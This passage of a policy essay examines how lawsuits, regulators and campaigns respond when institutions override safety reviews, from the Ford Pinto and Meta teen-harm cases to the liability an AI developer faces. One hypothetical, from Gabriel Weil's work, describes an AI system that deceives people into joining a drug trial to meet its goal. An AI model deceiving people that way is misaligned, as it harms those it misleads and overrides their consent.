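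Pressure from the regulator, NHTSA, eventually got Ford to fix the cars. Dowie's article prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, and in May 1978 the agency announced that it had provisionally found a defect. In June, days before a public hearing, Ford agreed to recall 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats to fit a plastic shield in front of the tank and a better filler pipe. This was nearly eight years after the Pinto's launch. The verdict four months earlier must have made fighting on look more expensive, but no court had ordered a recall, and the reduced award cost Ford very little. Prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide over three teenagers' deaths, but lost at trial in 1980.

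### What Meta knew

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving. One slide from 2019 told staff that "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The finding was weaker than it sounded, because it covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies and relied on their own impressions of Instagram's effect. The company replied that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Even so, it paused plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first article.

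Massachusetts, which sued Meta in 2023, alleged a clearer case of an executive overruling safety concerns. The state alleged that senior staff wanted to ban filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery because of the risk to young users, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg refused in 2020. According to the complaint, he said people wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing they were harmful.

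Massachusetts was one of 42 jurisdictions whose attorneys general took legal action against Meta in October 2023. They accused the company of knowingly building features that were addictive for children while assuring the public that its platforms were safe (The Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023). Thousands of families and school districts have also sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat.

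Section 230, a 1996 law, usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs have tried to get around it by suing over the companies' own choices, such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and misleading statements about safety. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal on this issue and refused to stop the states' trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026).

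### Two verdicts in March

New Mexico had sued Meta separately under its consumer protection law. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. The state's evidence included internal documents and testimony from former employees, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. Like the states' tobacco suits, the case didn't depend on showing what had made any one child ill.

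In the first of the bellwether trials, held in Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and that the two had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Meta blamed her difficult home life and said no single app could explain something as complicated as a teenager's mental health. But under California law she only had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, even if her family life was another. On 25 March the jury found for her and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which Meta and YouTube must share. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

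The award was trivial for the companies. Meta earned about $60 billion in profit in 2025, or nearly $7 million an hour. The verdict mattered more as a sign of what the other claims might be worth. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused the companies' request to overturn it in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

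By early November 2026 no second Los Angeles jury had reached a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the next plaintiff, R.K.C., who then withdrew the claims against Meta without a settlement. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all four companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with TikTok and YouTube, then Meta, then Snap, after jury selection had begun.

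The terms of the Snap deals are confidential, according to The News International's *Snap settles with teens in high-stakes trial over social media addiction*. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that the settlements spared executives from testifying and kept internal documents out of public view. Zuckerberg and the heads of Instagram and Snap had been expected to appear. The settlements may have been a good result for these teenagers, but they leave later plaintiffs with only one verdict to rely on, which Meta is appealing.

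### Orders and a settlement

In the second stage of the New Mexico case, a judge decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance. This is an old claim for conduct that harms the public at large, such as polluting a river. Meta argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right and that teenagers in the state used other apps too. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled against Meta. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, quote his comparison of Meta's effects on children to a factory's "noxious pollution", which spreads beyond the factory.

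A judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay an additional $567 million, most of it for treating young people, and to change its platforms for five years. The changes include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and a ban on sexualised conversations between children and Meta's chatbots. The judge declined to order changes to the algorithms that choose what users see, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026).

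The two New Mexico penalties totaled $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta's share price barely moved, according to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The changes the judge ordered could cost Meta more if they make teenagers spend less time on its apps. But *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) explains that the changes apply only in New Mexico, have no deadline, and face an appeal.

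The other states got much more, and got it sooner. Their trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg could be called to testify, Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every state, though not New Mexico's. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to these changes for users under 18, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists among others:

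- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Of the measures in these cases, the ban on filters comes closest to a court-approved reversal of a company's decision to reject its own staff's safety advice. If the Massachusetts complaint is right, Meta must now do for teenagers what its senior staff recommended six years earlier. Other parts of the settlement are weaker. It doesn't address infinite scroll, and few teenagers will use the plainer feed if they have to switch it on themselves.

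Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. The guaranteed part equals roughly 2% of its 2025 profit each year. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, puts the whole cost at about three months' profit. The states had asked for much more, so Meta may have found this a reasonable price for ending the trial. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users about data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta says it will appeal that too. If such penalties survive, a state could make a company pay far more for misleading the public than any jury has for harming a single teenager.

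Meta faced other pressure to change besides lawsuits. In October 2025, before any of the verdicts, it limited teenagers on Instagram to roughly what a PG-13 film could show. The South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Commends Meta’s Decision To Restrict Instagram Content* (2025) gave the attorneys general some of the credit, but Australia was also about to ban under-16s from social media, and Meta had reason to show other governments that it could regulate itself.

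The settlement may have achieved more than a court could have ordered. Critics quoted by Jackson argue that some of the changes would violate the right to free speech if a legislature or judge imposed them. Changes that a company agrees to voluntarily are much harder to challenge. But the users affected by the new limits and age checks had no say in the deal, and some privacy advocates expect Meta to collect more data on everyone to work out who is a child.

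The public may not learn whether the changes work. An independent auditor will get access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. Meta can reject the auditor's other recommendations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. By contrast, Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies opened millions of pages of internal documents to the public. If Meta rejects its auditor's recommendations, parents might only find out from another whistleblower or lawsuit.

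## How often does outside pressure work?

The Post Office scandal and the Meta settlement became widely known mostly because outsiders eventually won something. Overrides that nobody challenges rarely become famous, so we can't tell from the famous cases how often outside pressure works. Researchers have measured parts of the process, such as how often regulators go against their advisers and what agencies do after losing in court. But nobody seems to have followed a large set of overrides from the rejected warning to the final outcome.

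### How often the FDA overrides its advisers

The best figures come from the FDA, because its expert committees vote in public and its decisions are easy to look up. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the agency's later decisions. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of those votes concerned approving a new product, and the rest concerned new uses or safety measures. The FDA went against 22% of the votes, or about 83. In three-quarters of these it was stricter than its advisers, for example by turning down a drug they had endorsed.

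*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. It covered 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, with 298 votes that could be compared with an FDA decision. By November 2022 the FDA had departed from 36 of those votes (12%), and in 26 of the 36 it was less strict than its advisers.

The two studies differ mainly in how long they waited. A company whose drug gets a bad vote can run another trial and apply again. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median approval came 74 days after a favourable vote but 700 days after an unfavourable one, by which time the agency may have had evidence that the advisers never saw. Zhang and colleagues looked only one year ahead. At one year, the newer study's figures for new drugs show much the same pattern as theirs:

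| | Votes compared | FDA stricter than the advice | FDA less strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2008–2015 | 376 | about 62 | about 21 |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs only, after one year | 215 | 22 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, all votes, by November 2022 | 298 | 10 | 26 |

The eight approvals in the middle row come closest here to a regulator overriding a warning. The FDA's advisers had voted against 66 new drugs, and the agency approved about one in eight of them within a year. Some committees had only asked the agency to wait. The FDA approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the trial results its advisers had wanted to see first.

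MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the only major predictor Zhang and colleagues found of the FDA overriding its advisers was disagreement among them. Media attention made no significant difference. The link with disagreement is reassuring, because a vote of seven to six gives an agency little guidance. The approval of aducanumab was unusual because none of the advisers had supported the drug on the main question about its effectiveness.

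The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advisers have much influence. They may be good at predicting what the FDA already plans to do, and as Daval and colleagues point out, the agency may set up a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants. The override rate will also be very low if the agency consults its advisers only when it expects them to agree. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

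### What agencies do after losing in court

Agencies win most of the lawsuits against them. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013, in cases that cited *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71%. Agencies did nearly 25 percentage points better when the court applied *Chevron* deference than when it didn't, so challengers might win far more often now that the Supreme Court has ended that deference.

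But Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify a large set of appeals court decisions and found no consistent link between the deference rule in force and how often agencies won. Both findings could be right. Judges may have invoked *Chevron* mostly when they already found the agency's reading persuasive. And when courts become less deferential, agencies can write more careful decisions and challengers can bring weaker cases, which would leave the win rate about the same. The odds for people trying to enforce a safety review may therefore not have improved much since 2024.

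Even a challenger who wins may get only a procedural correction. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) studied how agencies fared in federal appeals courts between the 1960s and the 1980s, and followed a group of cases from the mid-1980s that had been remanded to the agencies. The challengers got major changes in about 40% of the remanded cases.

The share of overridden safety reviews that would prevail after a remand could differ from 40%. Many of the challengers were companies or individuals with their own disputes, and a major change could just as well have meant a weaker safety rule. The cases are also about forty years old. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined rules that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent back between 1985 and 1995 and found that the agencies usually still achieved their policy goals. Jordan studied only rules, which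 may explain part of the difference between the two findings. An agency can also give a challenger a large concession and still get most of what it wanted.

### A hundred overrides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that regulators override 100 safety reviews. Outsiders sue over only 15, because some reviews stay secret and many of the people at risk lack standing or can't afford a lawyer. The courts send five of those decisions back, and in two of the five the agency ends up doing what its reviewers recommended. Journalists write books about three of the disputes: the two successes and one heroic failure.

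| Cases counted | Substantive corrections | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The famous disputes | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Decisions that courts sent back | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| All the lawsuits | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| All the overrides | 2 of 100 | 2% |

Someone who had read only the three books would think that outsiders usually win. This is selection bias, because the way cases entered the sample is connected with how they turned out. The 13% is the most relevant figure for a lawyer deciding whether to take a new case. For someone who wants to know how well the courts protect the public from bad overrides, the figures nearer the bottom of the table are more useful.

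Even the 2% could mislead, because it leaves out leaders who backed down early. Suppose ten more agency heads wanted to override a review but followed it because they feared being sued. Nobody would record these cases as overrides. If they count as successes, outside pressure worked in 12 of 110 cases, or about 11%. If half of the 100 overrides were good decisions, a success rate near 100% would be undesirable because it would mean blocking many good decisions.

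The largest gap in the evidence is at the first step, counting how often regulators and developers reject safety reviews. Outside unusually open bodies such as the FDA's committees, nobody has a list of these overrides, and companies have strong reasons not to publish one.

### Boycotts and protests

Studies of campaigns have a similar problem, since they usually start from newspaper reports. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) asked why some companies gave in to boycotts that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. King found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and especially when their reputation had already suffered and their sales were falling. But the sample left out boycotts that no newspaper reported, so an ordinary boycott is probably less likely to succeed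 than the ones King studied.

King (2011) also found that a boycott that disrupts a company's business gets slightly more media coverage afterwards, and that continuing coverage increases the disruption. Large campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s did better when they targeted highly visible firms and when they had government support or heavy press scrutiny. This fits the Pinto case, in which a magazine article prompted the regulator to investigate.

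Protests can also worry investors. Share prices are available for 342 of the protests against listed US companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around each protest, the company's shares did about 1% worse on average than their past performance would predict. Excluding companies that had other big news at the time, such as a merger, the average shortfall was 0.4%.

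Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference to share prices. Shares did roughly 4 to 6 percentage points worse when the protest was about the treatment of workers or consumers than when it was about something else. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the newspaper was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

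If Northfield's shares were worth $2 billion, a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $20 million, or half the price of the redesign. That might be enough to get the board's attention. But the share price could recover within months, and these figures measure only how investors first reacted. They are not evidence that the companies then changed what they did.

Campaigns may also be growing less effective. In 2017 King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that he had never seen so many boycotts announced in such a short time, and that a company might do better to wait until the public moved on.

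### Do product lawsuits make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that more litigation probably does little to reduce accidents involving widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Customers avoid products that they know are dangerous, and regulators set safety standards, so companies may already have taken sensible precautions before anyone sues. Lawsuits are also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

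People who doubt that lawsuits improve safety rely on studies of three industries in which litigation grew quickly. Small-aircraft makers' spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but manufacturers kept selling essentially the same vaccine. John Graham studied American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no detectable effect of liability.

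Graham also examined five vehicle safety problems, including the Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that concern for the company's reputation and pressure from regulators would eventually have led to each improvement without lawsuits, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them. But a lawsuit that brings a recall like the Pinto's forward by a year can save lives, even if the recall would eventually have happened without it.

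The accident statistics are also an imprecise measure of aircraft safety. Pilots' mistakes cause most crashes of small aircraft, so even a real improvement in the aircraft might barely change the total. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the research is limited, but think a large effect would have been visible.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law, and they doubt that any body of law could pass such a test. They think Polinsky and Shavell put too much faith in markets and regulators. They also object that the cost-benefit analysis ignores the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately left fairness out, so better accident data would settle only part of this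 argument.

Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the further concern that liability can discourage companies from introducing new products that would be safer than the old ones if courts treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones.

Polinsky and Shavell's case is weakest where a company has overridden its own safety review and kept it private. Northfield's customers can't avoid a fault that only its engineers know about, and the regulator may not know either. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that market forces may fail when a harm is rare, hard to trace to its source or slow to appear, as lung cancer is. They also think the argument for liability is stronger when the victims are people other than customers, such as the neighbours of a house that burns down. They accept that a lawsuit can publicise a danger that customers and regulators would otherwise miss, as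 the tobacco suits did.

### Rosenberg and McCann

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) makes the best-known case against relying on courts. Rosenberg concludes that American courts can almost never bring about "significant social reform" on their own, by which he means policy change that affects the whole country. Judges can work only with the rights the law recognises, they aren't fully independent of politicians, and they have no money or staff to carry out their rulings.

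His main example is school segregation. The Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later only about 1% of black children in the South went to school with white children. By the 1972–73 school year the figure was about 91%. Congress had by then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools.

Rosenberg thinks courts can help if they have plenty of precedent to build on, substantial support from Congress and the president, and either some public support or only weak opposition. Something must also make people comply, such as a financial incentive, or officials who already want to act and can use the court's order as cover. The FDA's scientists were in roughly this position over Plan B. Without these conditions, he argues, litigation fails and also does harm, because it draws reformers' money and talent away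 from politics.

Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of the campaign for pay equity, is more hopeful. Pay equity meant equal pay for different jobs of comparable value. In 1974 a consultant's study for Washington State found that the state paid workers in jobs held mostly by women about 20% less than workers in comparable jobs held mostly by men. The state did little, and a union sued in 1982. The union won at trial in 1983 but lost on appeal in 1985. A few months later the state settled anyway, agreeing to raises worth about $100 million.

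McCann interviewed activists from many such disputes. He concluded that even unsuccessful lawsuits had brought publicity, persuaded women that their low pay violated their rights, and given unions something to bargain with.

The two books disagree less than their reputations suggest, since McCann accepts that a court ruling rarely changes much by itself. But Rosenberg looks for changes that court rulings caused, while McCann asks what workers gained by going to court. The Washington case can therefore count as a failure by Rosenberg's measure, because the courts rejected the claim, and as a success by McCann's, because the workers still gained from suing.

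Rosenberg and McCann do disagree about how litigation affects the rest of a campaign. Rosenberg thinks it usually takes effort away from other tactics, while McCann found that it brought members into the pay equity movement and made organising easier. Each has better evidence for the causes he studied than for campaigns in general. McCann also relies heavily on participants' memories, and participants may overrate what their lawsuits achieved. Rosenberg measures change nationally, so he can miss a gain that matters a great deal to one group of workers.

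Getting a regulator to follow one safety review is a much smaller change than Rosenberg's "significant social reform". Deanna Amato's case was enough to end income averaging under Robodebt. The subpostmasters fit Rosenberg's account better, because most of those convicted still needed Parliament to clear their names.

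## What changes when the institution is a private AI developer?

Deanna Amato could ask a court to declare her debt unlawful because a government department needs legal authority to act. A private AI developer needs no such authority, and the law rarely forbids its leaders to reject a safety review. People who object have to sue over some other wrong, such as an injury, a false statement or a board that neglected its duties.

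Suppose the safety team at Larkmoor, an invented AI developer, finds that users can easily get its new model to help them hack. The team recommends three more months of work, but the chief executive releases the model the following Monday. Six weeks later, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital cancels surgeries for two weeks.

### Regulator and developer compared

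| | US federal regulator | Private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Must explain its decision and deal with contrary evidence | Owes the public none, unless a statute or its own promise requires them |
| Record | Must give the court the evidence it had when it decided | Largely decides for itself what to write down |
| Requests for documents | Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act | The Act doesn't apply |
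| Petitions | Anyone can petition for a rule, and courts can review a refusal | Can leave a letter unanswered |
| Who can sue | Someone whom the decision injures or is about to injure | Someone with a separate claim, such as an injured person, a deceived customer or a shareholder |
| What a court can order | Cancellation, or a fresh decision | Usually money, sometimes an injunction |

A regulator's documents are less open than the table suggests. Agencies can withhold much of the advice their staff gave before a decision. They can also withhold confidential business information, so a request for test results that Larkmoor had shared with an agency would probably fail.

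Larkmoor's shareholders have a limited substitute. Delaware, whose law governs most large US companies, lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. In 2025 the state narrowed this right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes of board meetings and papers given to the board. So shareholders would probably see the safety team's report only if someone had sent it to the board.

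The last row of the table matters most. A court can send a licence back to a regulator because Congress gave the regulator a legal test to apply. Larkmoor has no such test for releasing a model, except under some recent statutes and agreements with attorneys general. Overriding a safety review is normally lawful in itself, and a judge who thinks the override reckless can't send the decision back to Larkmoor for reconsideration.

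### Can the hospital sue?

The hospital can sue Larkmoor for negligence, but it has to prove that Larkmoor's carelessness more likely than not caused the hospital's losses. Larkmoor would answer that the criminal could have used another company's model, or would have attacked three months later. To rebut this, the hospital needs the criminal's conversations with the model and evidence that three more months would have produced safeguards good enough to stop him.

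Courts are also reluctant to blame a company for a stranger's crime. OpenAI is being sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Larkmoor would find it harder to call the hospital attack unforeseeable, because its own safety team had predicted that kind of misuse.

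Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that runs the standard tests is unlikely to be liable when someone gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. Weil points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Likewise, a court is unlikely to treat not releasing a model as a precaution the developer should have taken.

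Northfield's engineers had a redesign to recommend. If Larkmoor's safety team named specific safeguards the company could have added, the hospital has a similar case. If the team knew only that the model wasn't ready, the hospital will find it much harder to show negligence.

**Is software a product?** In many states, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But courts developed these rules for physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The judges held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, though they thought a navigation chart or software might be. A chatbot resembles both the guide and the chart. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed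 insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

**Free speech.** At that early stage, the same judge wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Other courts may disagree. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the Florida State case too, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the amendment can't excuse the company's conduct. The defence has limits even for books. In 1997 another appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals.

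A chatbot's answers come from the developer's own model, so they are hard to treat like the user posts that Section 230 covers. The law's two original sponsors have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot merely repeats a web page.

**Arbitration.** OpenAI's terms for US users have required them to take most disputes to a private arbitrator and to give up class actions, unless they opt out soon after signing up. Arbitration has no jury, usually allows less discovery and rarely leads to a published decision, so a safety review may never become public. The hospital avoids this problem because it wasn't the customer, but one of Larkmoor's own users might have to arbitrate.

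### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Suppose the hospital overcomes these defences and wins $5 million. Larkmoor may still have paid too little, if the same weakness could have let someone shut down every hospital in the country. No lawsuit could recover the full cost of a disaster on that scale, because Larkmoor would go bankrupt first. Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. Once damages exceed what a company can pay, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

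Weil wants courts to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't find enough volunteers, and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

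0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 victims would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the general formula for one plaintiff's share is:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected cost of disasters too large for anyone to pay for, here $2 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss the developer should have expected from accidents it could pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the disaster, compared with the average injury. If precautions against such injuries would do only half as much as average to prevent the disaster, the plaintiff gets $10 million instead of $20 million. The fraction is meant to stop developers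 from escaping liability by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster.

The plan faces serious legal obstacles. Weil's punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit multiples that the Supreme Court generally allows. At nine times, the victims would get a total of $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion. The Court did uphold $10 million on a loss of $19,000 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that would include nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe.

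Weil also expects that most plaintiffs in AI cases won't be able to prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, though cases with a record of the developer overriding a safety review could be an exception. Weil would prefer legislators to drop that requirement and announce the new rules before the first accident.

The jury then has to estimate the risk. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the $2 billion would become $200 million, and experts on AI disagree by far more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and have to make them before anyone knows how the system fails. He thinks juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that such a "noisy signal" would make developers much more careful, and prefers government insurance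 priced according to risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another scheme, in which rival developers would share the damages that one firm couldn't pay, with the riskier firms paying more.

The timing of accidents may be a bigger problem. In Weil's example, the developer pays for the whole $2 billion risk after a single drug trial. If it had expected only a one in ten chance of such an accident, its expected penalty would have been $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion for the expected penalty to match the risk. Weil accepts that the plan fails if small accidents are rare. If there were 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover disasters up to 1,000 times the size a developer can insure, but with ten the limit would be ten times. For a developer that can insure up to $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion, and the catastrophe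 in the example falls between them.

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before they release a dangerous model. An insurer that read Larkmoor's safety review could then block the release by refusing to cover the model, a power the safety team lacked. But insurers can price only losses they could pay, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats threats to humanity's existence as clearly uninsurable.

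### False claims about safety

If Larkmoor advertised its safeguards as strong after its own team had found them weak, an attorney general could sue it for deceiving customers. New Mexico won against Meta on this kind of claim without proving what had made any one child ill. A published safety framework makes such a suit easier. Courts usually dismiss "we take safety seriously" as sales talk, but they can check whether a developer ran a particular test it promised to run before release. However, Larkmoor can avoid this liability by promising less.

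Investors can sue over false statements too. The federal ban on securities fraud covers private companies, but only people who bought or sold shares can sue for damages under it, and few people trade shares in a private developer. A stock market listing would change this in several ways:

- Thousands of investors could sue together, and courts would usually presume that they had relied on a public statement because it affected the share price.
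- Larkmoor would have to describe its main risks in a document filed for the listing. It could be liable for a serious error or omission there even if it had made an honest mistake.
- It would have to keep reporting to investors afterwards, which would give it more occasions to be wrong.

Reuters (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop AI, are already publicly traded.

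Boeing shows how a safety review can matter in such a case. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. An internal review found that the software posed a continuing safety problem, and Boeing began to redesign it, but the company publicly said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the securities regulator's claim that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings.

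Under securities law, Boeing could have kept flying the plane if it had told investors about the problem. Larkmoor could likewise override its safety team and have a good defence to a fraud claim if it described the danger accurately in its filings. Customers and legislators could then at least learn about the danger from those filings.

### The directors' duty to listen

Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors, alleging breach of a duty that comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to them, and must not knowingly ignore the problems reported. Judges have repeatedly described this as one of the hardest claims to win in company law.

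Suing directors for failing to oversee safety became somewhat easier in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case brought after Blue Bell ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Later that year, another Delaware court allowed a suit against the directors of Clovis, a drug company, who had allegedly ignored signs that it was exaggerating the results of a cancer drug trial.

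The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and an ombudsman to hear staff concerns. The company's safety problems continued after these changes, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

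*Caremark* gives an AI developer's board a reason to make sure that safety reviews reach it, but much less reason to follow them, because Larkmoor's directors, like Northfield's, could reject a report in good faith with little risk of liability.

Delaware judges have also mostly applied the duty where a company broke the law. In 2022 one of them dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose weak security had let hackers into its customers' systems, partly because the directors hadn't allowed the company to break any law. AI developers have had few detailed safety rules to follow, unlike food and aircraft makers, though each new statute gives shareholders more possible grounds for a claim.

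### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. This protects a board that wants to follow an expensive safety recommendation, because shareholders can't easily complain that it gave up profit.

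The balancing duty does little to compel an unwilling board. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. The people at risk can't enforce the duty, and at an unlisted company only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. At the $852 billion valuation that Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives for OpenAI, 2% would cost about $17 billion. After a listing, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so an ordinary pension fund could sue.

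### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission in court. He helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018, started a rival called xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity meant to benefit humanity into a business that made them rich. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that his lawyer compared this to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos.

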